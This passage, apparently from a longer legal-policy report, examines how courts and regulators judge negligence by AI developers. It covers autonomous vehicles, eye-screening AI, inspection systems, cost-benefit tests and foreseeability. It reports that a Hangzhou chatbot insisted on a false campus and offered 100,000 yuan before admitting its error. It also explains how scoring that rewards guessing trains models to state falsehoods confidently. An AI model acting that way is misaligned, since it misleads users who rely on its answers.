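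The case-by-case test is closer to how the law treats people. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still liable for harm caused by one careless operation. A car does only what its design makes it do, but its engineers, like the surgeon, could have taken more care. If a simple change would have stopped the cars from running that red light, it is hard to see why good results elsewhere in the city should excuse the engineers from making it. Averages can also hide who gets hurt. Most of the 60 might be cyclists whom human drivers would not have hit, while people in cars get most of the benefit.

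The case-by-case test is also less of a threat to safe technology than it may seem. If each of the 60 claims costs $200,000, the developer pays $12 million a year for a fleet that prevents 500 injuries, and it has a strong reason to find out what went wrong. The test would do far more damage if it were used to decide whether the cars may drive at all, because the city would go back to 1,000 injuries in order to avoid 60.

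The test can be difficult to apply because a court has to imagine what a person would have done. METI describes a proposal to compare the car's reaction time, taken from its black-box recorder, with an average driver's. This works well for late braking, but less well for a car that reacts promptly to a signal it has misread.

METI uses both tests. It counts good accident statistics as one factor against finding a defect. But in its warehouse robot example, where a bug disables a basic safety function, it thinks a court would probably find a defect even if accidents at the site had fallen. Giving the specific failure more weight than the overall record seems right for deciding compensation. A good overall record can show that the developer was right to release the system, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the developer should have prevented a particular accident. The victim should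 still have to identify a feasible change that would have prevented the accident without injuring more people elsewhere.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport minister to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads should be safer with them than without them. The Act also requires a vehicle to drive legally, which means with an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic rules. These provisions are not yet in force. They concern permission to use the road, not compensation, though a court looking for a standard of care might well borrow from them.

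In June 2026, the Department for Transport consulted on draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions, official bodies that advise on law reform, had earlier suggested three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

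The Department chose the careful and competent driver as its standard. It considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or intoxicated. Some respondents thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. The Department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that adding one would delay vehicles that are likely to improve safety. The draft calls for developers who compare their vehicles with human drivers to use data from similar places and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Such data will be hard to find, since ordinary crash records mix those drivers with everyone else.

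The Department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Crash figures also arrive too late, because the minister has to decide before the vehicles have driven very far. The draft therefore describes how vehicles should behave. They should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, and avoid increasing the risk disproportionately for any group of road users. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard, modelled on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

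The Department believes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible for the situations examiners think to test. When a person takes a driving test, the examiner can assume a lifetime of experience with children, dogs and advertisements. The examiner can't assume this of a learned system, which may pass every exercise and still fail at one unusual junction. The behavioural test therefore needs to be supplemented with figures from real driving, and the minister will have to publish an assessment of the vehicles' performance every year.

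### What a clean record proves

The simplest evidence from real use is a record without failures. To work out how strong this evidence is, let *p* be the unknown probability that the system fails in a single trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that a failure in one does not change the probability of a failure in another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

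If *p* is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck that occurs one time in twenty, and so look for the value of *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

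A delivery robot that has crossed 3,000 roads without a mistake could still be making one mistake in every 1,000 crossings. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 crossings without a mistake. A fleet making 5,000 crossings a day would complete those in six days, but would need 600 days to show a rate below one in a million.

Road deaths are much rarer than that. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives an *n* of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

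Even a very good system could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would average 1.5 deaths every 275 million miles, so a regulator that required zero deaths over that distance would reject it 78% of the time.

The assumption of independence also favors the developer, because it overstates how much the test miles show. Driving the same ten streets a million times provides little evidence of how a car will perform on other streets. All copies of the software may make the same mistake at the same junction, so a thousand cars do not provide a thousand independent tests. If the developer changes the software halfway through testing, the early miles are partly evidence about a different system.

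For these reasons, researchers usually study more common events, such as crashes that injure someone, and compare how many occurred with how many they would expect from human drivers.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo now has enough mileage to compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it estimates 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 185 crashes with injuries instead of about 1,025, and about 3 crashes with deaths or serious injuries instead of 58.

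Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but outside researchers have reached similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest such study, and was supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers often do not report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22% met that standard, including the doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways because driverless Waymo cars did not yet use them.

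| | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| All areas, injury crashes only | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure means very little because it rests on two crashes in about half a million miles. The San Francisco figure is more informative because it covers 16 million miles, and it shows an advantage about half as large as in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Someone injured in San Francisco could reasonably object to a single national percentage, because it would hide that difference.

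The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars crashed with cyclists 19% more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes, too few to show which was safer for cyclists. The true rate could be anything from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's more recent count shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

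Nobody died in a crash with any company's driverless car during the study period, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate for these areas, Waymo's 50 million miles would be expected to include about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Teoh and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their comparison. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The results apply only to Waymo, because its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage. The researchers also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a service "safe", since the human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

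Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of the miles. Their crash rate would be as low as Waymo's only if they had 28% of the crashes and careless drivers, covering the other 10% of the miles, had 72%. That split is hard to believe, so Waymo's cars probably crash less often than careful drivers too, though by a smaller margin than 68%.

Other methods give similar results. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) divided the crashes in 56.7 million miles into eleven types. According to the Department for Transport, the company's research over that distance showed 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The Department also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Insurance claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police,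 so this result avoids the main problem with Teoh's study, although Waymo supplied the data.

The most serious criticism concerns where the cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. This finding is compatible with the cars' good record, because millions of safe miles on city streets provide almost no evidence about freeway roadworks, and a small number of freeway trips barely affects the average. Taking the cars off freeways dealt with the specific danger and kept the safer driving elsewhere.

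### Eye screening and targets set in advance

A developer can also set a target before a trial and then test the AI on people for whom the correct answer is known. The best-known example is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. The AI decides, without review by a specialist, whether the patient needs to see one. The American medical regulator, the FDA, authorised it in April 2018.

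The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy at ten American clinics. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for the AI after about four hours of training. Professional photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded these to establish the correct diagnosis.

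The researchers had set two main targets. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the AI detects, had to exceed 85%, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the AI clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The AI achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It gave a result for 96.1% of the 852 patients whom the reading centre could grade, and could not use the photographs of the other 33.

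The AI met its targets but still missed about one in eight patients with the disease. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial measured how often the AI was right, but it did not have doctors examine the same patients under ordinary conditions. Applying METI's human benchmark therefore requires other evidence of how often a reasonable doctor would have been right.

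If a developer leaves unusable images out of the accuracy figures, an AI that rejects every difficult image as unusable will look very accurate. Rejecting an image is fairly safe if the clinic then refers the patient to a specialist, but the patient has to make the journey, and some will not go.

Later studies of other eye-screening systems had mixed results. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee et al., 2021) tested seven systems on about 312,000 images from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) studied Google's system in Thai clinics, where it rejected about a fifth of the images, partly because nurses had to take them in poorly darkened rooms.

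*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports good results from a Google system in Thailand. Among 7,651 patients, the AI detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists it was compared with detected 85%. Their false alarm rates were almost the same. Good performance can carry over into ordinary clinics, but a developer cannot assume that it will.

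### Why test results may not carry over

The most obvious reason is that the inputs change, as they did in the Thai clinics. A developer may have trained and tested an AI on sharp images from good cameras in dark rooms, but a busy clinic may have none of these. Starship gave a similar explanation for the Tallinn accident, citing the night-time lighting and an illuminated advertisement.

The mix of cases can also change, which matters even if the AI is as accurate as it was in the trial. About 24% of the patients in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, partly because the researchers sought out people at higher risk. Among 1,000 such patients, an AI with the trial's sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag about 209 and wrongly flag about 71, so a quarter of its alarms would be false. In a clinic where only 5% have the disease, it would correctly flag about 44 and wrongly flag about 88.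 Two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and staff who notice this may start to ignore them.

Developers can also overestimate an AI's accuracy by reusing the same test images. If a team tries twenty versions on those images and keeps the one with the highest score, some of that score is luck that won't carry over to new patients. To avoid this, developers should reserve some cases for a final test after the design is finished. The researchers in the IDx-DR trial went further by setting the targets in advance and testing the AI on new patients.

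METI suggests that a business should start from the standard of quality and safety the job has always required, study the developer's test results and the AI's known errors, look for differences between the test conditions and its own, and then test the AI where it will be used. One way to do this is to run the AI alongside the existing staff for a while, without letting it act, and compare its answers with theirs.

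By the rule of three, a local test can show that an AI misses fewer than 1% of people with a disease only if it includes about 300 patients who have the disease and the AI detects every one. If 5% of a clinic's patients have the disease, the clinic has to screen about 6,000 people to find 300. Few clinics can do that alone, but a developer can collect results from all of its customers.

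## How far a developer has to go in improving accuracy

A developer could usually make an AI somewhat better with more data, time or money, however well it does in testing. METI expects improvement "to a reasonably feasible extent", which excuses a developer from improvements that are impossible and from some that are possible but expensive. METI does not explain how to tell when an improvement is too expensive to be reasonable.

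### The blade that the AI missed

METI comes closest to an answer in its bag-inspection case. A contractor's AI sends doubtful X-ray images to human reviewers. The contractor has adjusted the AI to detect about 98% of foreign objects a millimetre or larger under specific conditions. For the first three years nothing serious gets through, and the only complaints are about scraps of paper or fabric. In the fourth year, the AI misses a two-centimetre cutter blade, which injures a consumer.

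Lot numbers and the AI's logs make it possible to trace how the AI missed the blade. The blade was well within the range of objects the AI could detect, but it lay behind a component of the bag. The AI passed the image at the first screening, so no reviewer saw it. METI describes this miss as extremely unlikely.

METI asks whether the developer designed the AI to make misses as unlikely as possible, given that the purpose was to keep the bags safe. It thinks the developer is unlikely to be liable if the AI performed as well as a reasonable human inspector and met the contract. Its reasons are that nobody can guarantee an AI will always behave as intended, that development can achieve only limited precision, and that the developer built this AI only for the contractor's purposes.

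METI's design measures for the developer include identifying the sizes, positions and materials that make objects hard to detect. Omitting a listed measure is not automatically a breach, but this one matters a great deal here because the blade's position made it hard to detect.

The 98% figure does not show whether the developer had dealt with that problem. It is an average over objects of many sizes, and a blade twenty times the minimum size should be much easier to find than a one-millimetre chip. An AI could reach 98% overall and still miss half the blades behind a metal buckle, if few of the test objects were behind one. METI's conclusion therefore depends on whether the developer had tested the AI on metal behind components, a detail missing from its example.

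METI's wording also varies. The general rule is improvement to a "reasonably feasible extent", the discussion of the inspection case refers to reducing misses "to the extent possible", and the list of measures refers to "developmentally feasible bounds". The provisional translation may explain some of this. But a duty to do what is possible is stricter than a duty to do what is reasonable, and lawmakers elsewhere have argued over almost the same words.

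### Four tests of what is feasible

American lawyers often start with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking precautions, the probability that the barge would break away, and the gravity of the resulting injury. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the usual short form. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

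B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a developer should compare the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces P × L. Suppose a $1,000 sensor cuts the chance of a $100,000 injury from 3% to 1%. It saves $2,000 in expected losses, so a careful developer would fit it. A second $1,000 sensor that cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5% saves only $500, so the formula does not require it.

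Htin argues that B, the burden of precautions in the Hand formula, is largely undefined for developers of AI. Engineers can debug ordinary software line by line, but not a neural network with billions of parameters. Courts may then infer from the accident that the developer left out some precaution. Htin would define B as the cost of complying with a recognised technical standard, and would presume negligence after an unexplained injury unless the developer proved that it had complied.

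The concern about hindsight is fair, but B is easier to estimate than Htin suggests. An injured person only has to name one precaution, such as testing the AI on blades behind buckles, rather than work out the price of a flawless AI, and a court can estimate the cost of that precaution. Developers also tend to have better figures for P than most manufacturers, because they measure error rates while building the system.

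British workplace-safety law demands more than the American formula. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers and the designers of equipment for use at work must ensure safety so far as is "reasonably practicable". The courts take that phrase's meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the unsupported side of a mine road fell on him. An employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still required if its burden is somewhat greater than the harm it would prevent. The courts have not fixed a ratio, and the defendant has to prove that it did enough. Breaching the Act's general duties is a crime and does not in itself entitle the victim to compensation, but the test shows how a court could give extra weight to safety while still considering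 the burden of precautions.

The European Union started from a stricter position. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act proposed that companies should reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable because it left no room for considering cost. Every company has to stop reducing risk somewhere, and one that cannot admit to weighing costs will stop at an arbitrary point without properly justifying it. In 2010, the Commission had similarly objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh costs against benefits, even with a heavy weighting towards reducing risk.

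The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the final wording, which requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Read alone, this would require every improvement that engineers know how to make, whatever the cost. But other parts of the article limit the duty to risks that a company can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and require the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Legal scholars disagree about how far this allows a company to consider cost. The article probably has to allow some consideration of cost, because a developer can always collect another million images, and a duty that ignored cost would never end.

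These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery, which would include most warehouse robots, to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent requirements by August 2028. The amendments count AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for quality control unrelated to safety. A system that searches bags for blades therefore seems to count as a safety component, although it would be high-risk only if it also met the Act's other conditions.

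The simplest test to apply is common practice, under which a developer has done enough if it uses the methods that other competent developers use. Developers then have a good idea in advance of what they have to do, but the required level of care depends on how careful the industry already is.

### The value of one more percentage point

An example with invented figures shows how much these tests differ. Suppose a developer supplies its inspection AI to 50 contractors, and each checks a million bags a year, 100 of which contain metal. The AI misses 2 of those 100. One missed piece in five injures someone, and the average injury costs $10,000. The example leaves out the human reviewers to keep the arithmetic simple.

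Raising detection from 98% to 99% would prevent one miss a year for each contractor, or 50 in total. This would prevent 10 injuries and save $100,000 a year, or $500,000 over the AI's five years of use. Going from 99% to 99.5% would save half as much, and going from 99.5% to 99.75% would save a quarter as much. Each step is harder than the one before. Suppose also that competing products still detect 98%.

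| Improvement in detection | Cost to the developer | Harm prevented over five years | American formula | Reasonably practicable | Technically feasible, read literally | Common practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 99% | $300,000 | $500,000 | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| 99% to 99.5% | $400,000 | $250,000 | Not required | Probably required | Required | Not required |
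| 99.5% to 99.75% | $5,000,000 | $125,000 | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |

The British and American tests give different results in the second row. The improvement costs 1.6 times as much as the harm it prevents, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate. In the third row, the cost is 40 times the benefit, and only a literal reading of the European wording would require the developer to pay it.

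When people could get hurt, METI's own phrase probably sets a standard close to the British test. METI judges care partly by the gravity of the interests at stake, and it is reluctant to let efficiency count in an AI's favour when life or health is in serious danger. A developer would have trouble calling it reasonable to save $150,000 by declining the second improvement, knowing that 25 more people would be injured.

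The results depend heavily on the size of the developer's business. A developer with one contractor would have to spend $300,000 to go from 98% to 99% accuracy, which would prevent $10,000 of harm over five years. With 50 contractors, the same work is well worth doing. Software costs about the same to improve however many copies are in use, so under the cost-benefit formula, a successful product has to be more accurate than a niche one. This is good policy overall, but it is hard to justify to someone injured by the niche product, who was exposed to a larger risk.

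The severity of the injury matters just as much. If each injury cost more than $400,000, even the last improvement in the table would be worth paying for. That might well be true of an AI that checks baby food for glass.

A developer can also raise the detection rate without improving the AI, by lowering its alarm threshold. Suppose the AI wrongly flags 1% of clean bags at its present setting, which is about 10,000 a year for each contractor. A lower threshold raises detection to 99% but also increases false alarms to 3%, or about 30,000. The contractor then has to open 20,000 more bags to find one more piece of metal. At a minute each and $30 an hour, this costs $10,000 and prevents $2,000 of expected harm. Retraining the AI would cost only $1,200 for each miss prevented.

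The developer may still prefer the lower threshold, because the developer pays for the retraining, while the contractors pay the people who open the bags. A court should ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. Otherwise it would credit the developer with an improvement the developer had not made.

### The Hangzhou chatbot ruling

A Chinese court has applied the common-practice test to an AI that gave a wrong answer. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, a man asked a chatbot about applying to a university in June 2025, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, it replied that the campus did exist and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the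 Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company that had developed and ran the chatbot there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company, because an AI has no legal personality and the company had not used it to make promises. For the false information, the court applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code instead of strict product liability. It reasoned that a general chatbot is a service with no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality, that its information is not usually highly dangerous, and that the company has little ability to foresee or control individual answers. It also reasoned that strict liability might burden companies unduly and hold back the industry.

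The company therefore had to take reasonable care, which the court divided into three duties. It had to screen strictly for illegal and harmful content, warn users prominently that answers could be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also used retrieval, in which the system looks up sources before it answers. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the company had completed the required security filings and shown that it used several layers of guardrails.

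Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in the newspaper that a company is at fault if its chatbot produces illegal content at all, but owes only suitable efforts to make its output accurate. METI takes a similar approach, under which a developer can have taken enough care even if its AI misses a blade.

The court's four reasons fit a general chatbot much better than an AI that acts without human review. An inspection AI has one specific use, and anyone can check its quality by putting blades in bags. METI's warehouse robot weighs 300 kilograms unloaded, so its mistakes are physically dangerous, unlike a chatbot's false statement about a campus. The developer of a narrow system can also limit the tasks and conditions in which it operates. Only the argument about burdening the industry applies to these systems without much change. Xiao Wan, who heads one of the Hangzhou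 court's tribunals, warned the public not to treat today's generative AI as a replacement for their own decisions, which suggests that the court had assistive AI in mind.

The ruling leaves room for a stricter approach. According to CTILS, the court said that services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling must meet higher technical requirements. The outcome also did not depend on the court's view of the company's care, because the man had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost any money, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision.

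### When common practice is careless

Common practice is an imperfect test of reasonable care because a whole industry can be careless. Learned Hand dealt with this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. Their crews would have heard the weather warnings if they had had working radio receivers, but most tug owners did not supply them. Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

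When customers suffer from a product's mistakes, some will switch to a better one, and competition will gradually improve the industry's habits. This pressure is weaker when an AI's mistakes hurt people who didn't choose it. The buyer of a delivery robot is not usually the person it hits, and a shopper who cuts a hand on a defective blade did not choose the software that inspected it. If every developer skips the same test to save money, none of them loses customers.

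Another difficulty with the Hangzhou standard is that, in CTILS's account, companies have to bring their systems up to the "average market level" of reliability. At any time, many systems will be below average, including some that are only slightly worse than very good competitors. The newspaper's version is more workable because it refers to measures in common use, which every company can adopt.

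Common practice still deserves some weight because it is good evidence that a precaution is feasible and affordable, since other companies already pay for it. Relying on it also lets developers plan, and guards against the risk that a judge with no engineering experience may overestimate how easily they could have prevented an accident. For similar reasons, Choi suggests judging developers by professional custom, with an exception for obviously unacceptable practices. Htin goes further and would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already gives a defence to developers who follow such standards. But a standard for managing risk mostly describes a process, and a developer could follow all of it without testing specific cases such as a blade behind a buckle.

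Common practice works best as a minimum. A developer that falls below it should have to explain why. If a developer has met it, the injured person should have to identify a better precaution that was available at the time and worth its cost. This approach keeps most of the predictability that the Hangzhou court wanted, and it would still have held the tug owners liable. It also fits METI's wording, which concerns what a developer could feasibly have done rather than what its competitors were doing.

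### Ways of raising accuracy and their limits

To name a better precaution, one has to know something about what developers can do. For a system like the inspection AI, the most direct method is to collect more examples of the conditions in which it fails. These accumulate slowly in ordinary use. In the invented example, the 50 contractors together handle 5,000 bags containing metal each year. If one piece in fifty lies behind a component, the developer gets about 100 such images a year, spread across every size and shape of metal.

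Deliberately putting blades behind buckles would be much quicker. By the rule of three, 300 such bags without a miss would show a miss rate below 1% in that position, provided the bags and blades varied enough to count as separate tests. At one bag a minute, this takes five hours. Finding the weakness costs far less than fixing it, and a developer would have to spend those five hours looking under any plausible reading of "reasonably feasible". If the AI failed the test and the developer couldn't afford to retrain it, the developer could at least tell the contractor to have people check bags with large metal fittings.

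Other rare conditions are much harder to stage. A self-driving car may encounter roadworks, rain, low sun and a confusing sign at once, and no company can test every combination. Large amounts of ordinary driving data help less than one might expect. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles without a human driver, but the company still paused its freeway rides after repeated incidents in construction zones.

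Testing close to real use helps a developer find conditions it has overlooked. For the inspection AI, this means testing on the contractor's own X-ray machine, at its normal speed, with the bags the contractor handles. These conditions can differ sharply from the developer's own, as they did in the Thai eye clinics, where rooms were poorly darkened. But a realistic test only measures the problem and doesn't fix it, and the result may no longer hold when the contractor takes on a new type of bag.

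Language models need other methods, because their characteristic error is to state something false with confidence. *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, a University of Hong Kong study by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models and distinguished factual errors, which contradict the facts, from faithfulness errors, in which a model departs from the context it was given. The models were better at avoiding faithfulness errors. The ranking is out of date, since GPT-5 came first, but the distinction helps to explain why retrieval works. A model given the university's admissions page doesn't have to remember which campuses exist and only has to report the page faithfully, which models do better than recalling facts.

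Retrieval can fail because the search finds the wrong page, the page itself is wrong, or the model adds something that no page contains, as Google's AI summary did in the Munich case. The Hangzhou chatbot also used retrieval and still invented a campus. A court should therefore ask how much a developer's retrieval system reduced errors, not just whether the developer had one.

Developers can also train a model to admit that it does not know. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a model with a 10% chance of being right does better on average by guessing, so training a model to score well teaches it to guess. The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering gains

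*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Letting a model decline to answer some questions reduces wrong answers but does not give the model any new knowledge. Someone has to deal with the questions it declines, as with the images that Google's eye-screening system rejected in Thailand.

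The method also depends on the model estimating *p* realistically. In METI's inspection case, the AI already sent uncertain images to people, but it passed the bag with the blade because it was not uncertain about that image. Rewarding it for reporting uncertainty would have helped only if the training had also taught it that metal behind a component is hard to see.

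## Foreseeing the outputs that could do harm

A developer will test its AI on blades behind buckles only if someone on the team thinks of it. Negligence law requires that kind of forethought, but it does not hold a company responsible for damage that no careful developer could have foreseen. Liability therefore depends largely on how precisely a developer has to foresee the damage.

### The kind of harm and the exact output

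In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a lamp burning a child was enough for liability, even though nobody would have expected an explosion. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotten boat on its land. Two teenagers propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The council was liable because it should have expected children to meddle with the boat and get hurt, even if not in this way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites both cases as examples of how British courts favour people with physical injuries.

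Most American courts take a similar approach when they decide whether someone was careless. In an example Abungu repeats, two friends who drive home equally drunk are equally negligent, although one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. But American courts also consider foreseeability at two other points, where a developer has more room to argue. In states such as New York, a judge looks closely at the facts to decide whether the defendant owed a duty, and may dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. A claim can also fail on causation if an unexpected chain of events caused the harm.

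Under the British approach, it would have been enough for the developer of the Tallinn delivery robot to foresee that a robot might enter the road on a red light and cause a traffic accident. The developer would not have had to foresee that a lit advertisement would help to confuse the robot, or that the injured people would be standing in a bus.

### The argument from unpredictability

A developer might still argue that its AI was too unpredictable for it to foresee the harm:

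1. A developer is negligent only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm.
2. To foresee the harm, it would have had to foresee the output that caused it.
3. Nobody, including the developer, can predict when a learned system will go wrong or what it will then do.
4. The developer therefore could not have foreseen the harm, and was not negligent.

Abungu finds versions of this argument in the work of many legal scholars. One of them, Yavar Bathaee, asks how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system's builders cannot.

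Premise 2 is the weak step, since *Hughes* contradicts it. Premise 3 is largely true but proves less than it seems to. If tests show that the signal reader occasionally mistakes red for green, the developer knows that some robots will cross on red and can prepare for it.

Every developer knows that its AI will sometimes be wrong and that someone may get hurt. If that knowledge were enough to make an accident foreseeable, developers would be liable for every accident, which would in effect be strict liability. The description of the danger has to be general enough for a careful developer to have thought of it beforehand, and specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The robot may misread a signal at night near bright lights" meets both requirements, because a developer can test for it, while "the robot may hurt someone" is too general to suggest a precaution.

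Abungu also challenges premise 3. In his view, developers have made their systems unpredictable by choosing designs that learn their own rules, because these are more accurate than simpler models that people can interpret. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers use this unpredictability as a defence. He proposes that American judges should treat injuries from an autonomous AI's malfunction, misalignment or misuse as foreseeable when deciding whether a duty exists, and leave the details of the accident to the jury.

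*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes a readable model that Rich Caruana and colleagues built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They saw that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern in the hospital's records was real, probably because asthma patients sought help early and got emergency treatment. But a hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. An opaque model would have learned the same pattern without anyone seeing it.

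The argument is less persuasive when no readable model could do the job. Engineers have no short list of rules that reliably finds a traffic light in a camera image, so a robot's developer has to choose between an opaque signal reader and no camera-based reader. Abungu's reasoning still applies to the decision to release the robot, because a company that releases a system whose individual errors it cannot predict has chosen to expose people to those errors.

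Abungu considers a serious objection to relaxing the foreseeability requirement, taken from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating. Nobody can take precautions against something they cannot anticipate, so liability for it will not make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that victims would at least be compensated, and that developers might turn to more transparent models. The objection seems right for a hazard that no reasonable search would have found, but a developer that never searched cannot rely on it.

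### Surprises with and without a human user

Selbst distinguishes several things that a defendant might fail to foresee, including the kind of harm, the particular risk and the person harmed. He thinks a tool that only advises people changes none of these. His example is AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with the help of a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake. The move was unpredictable but still a move in Go, whereas calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a quite different sense.

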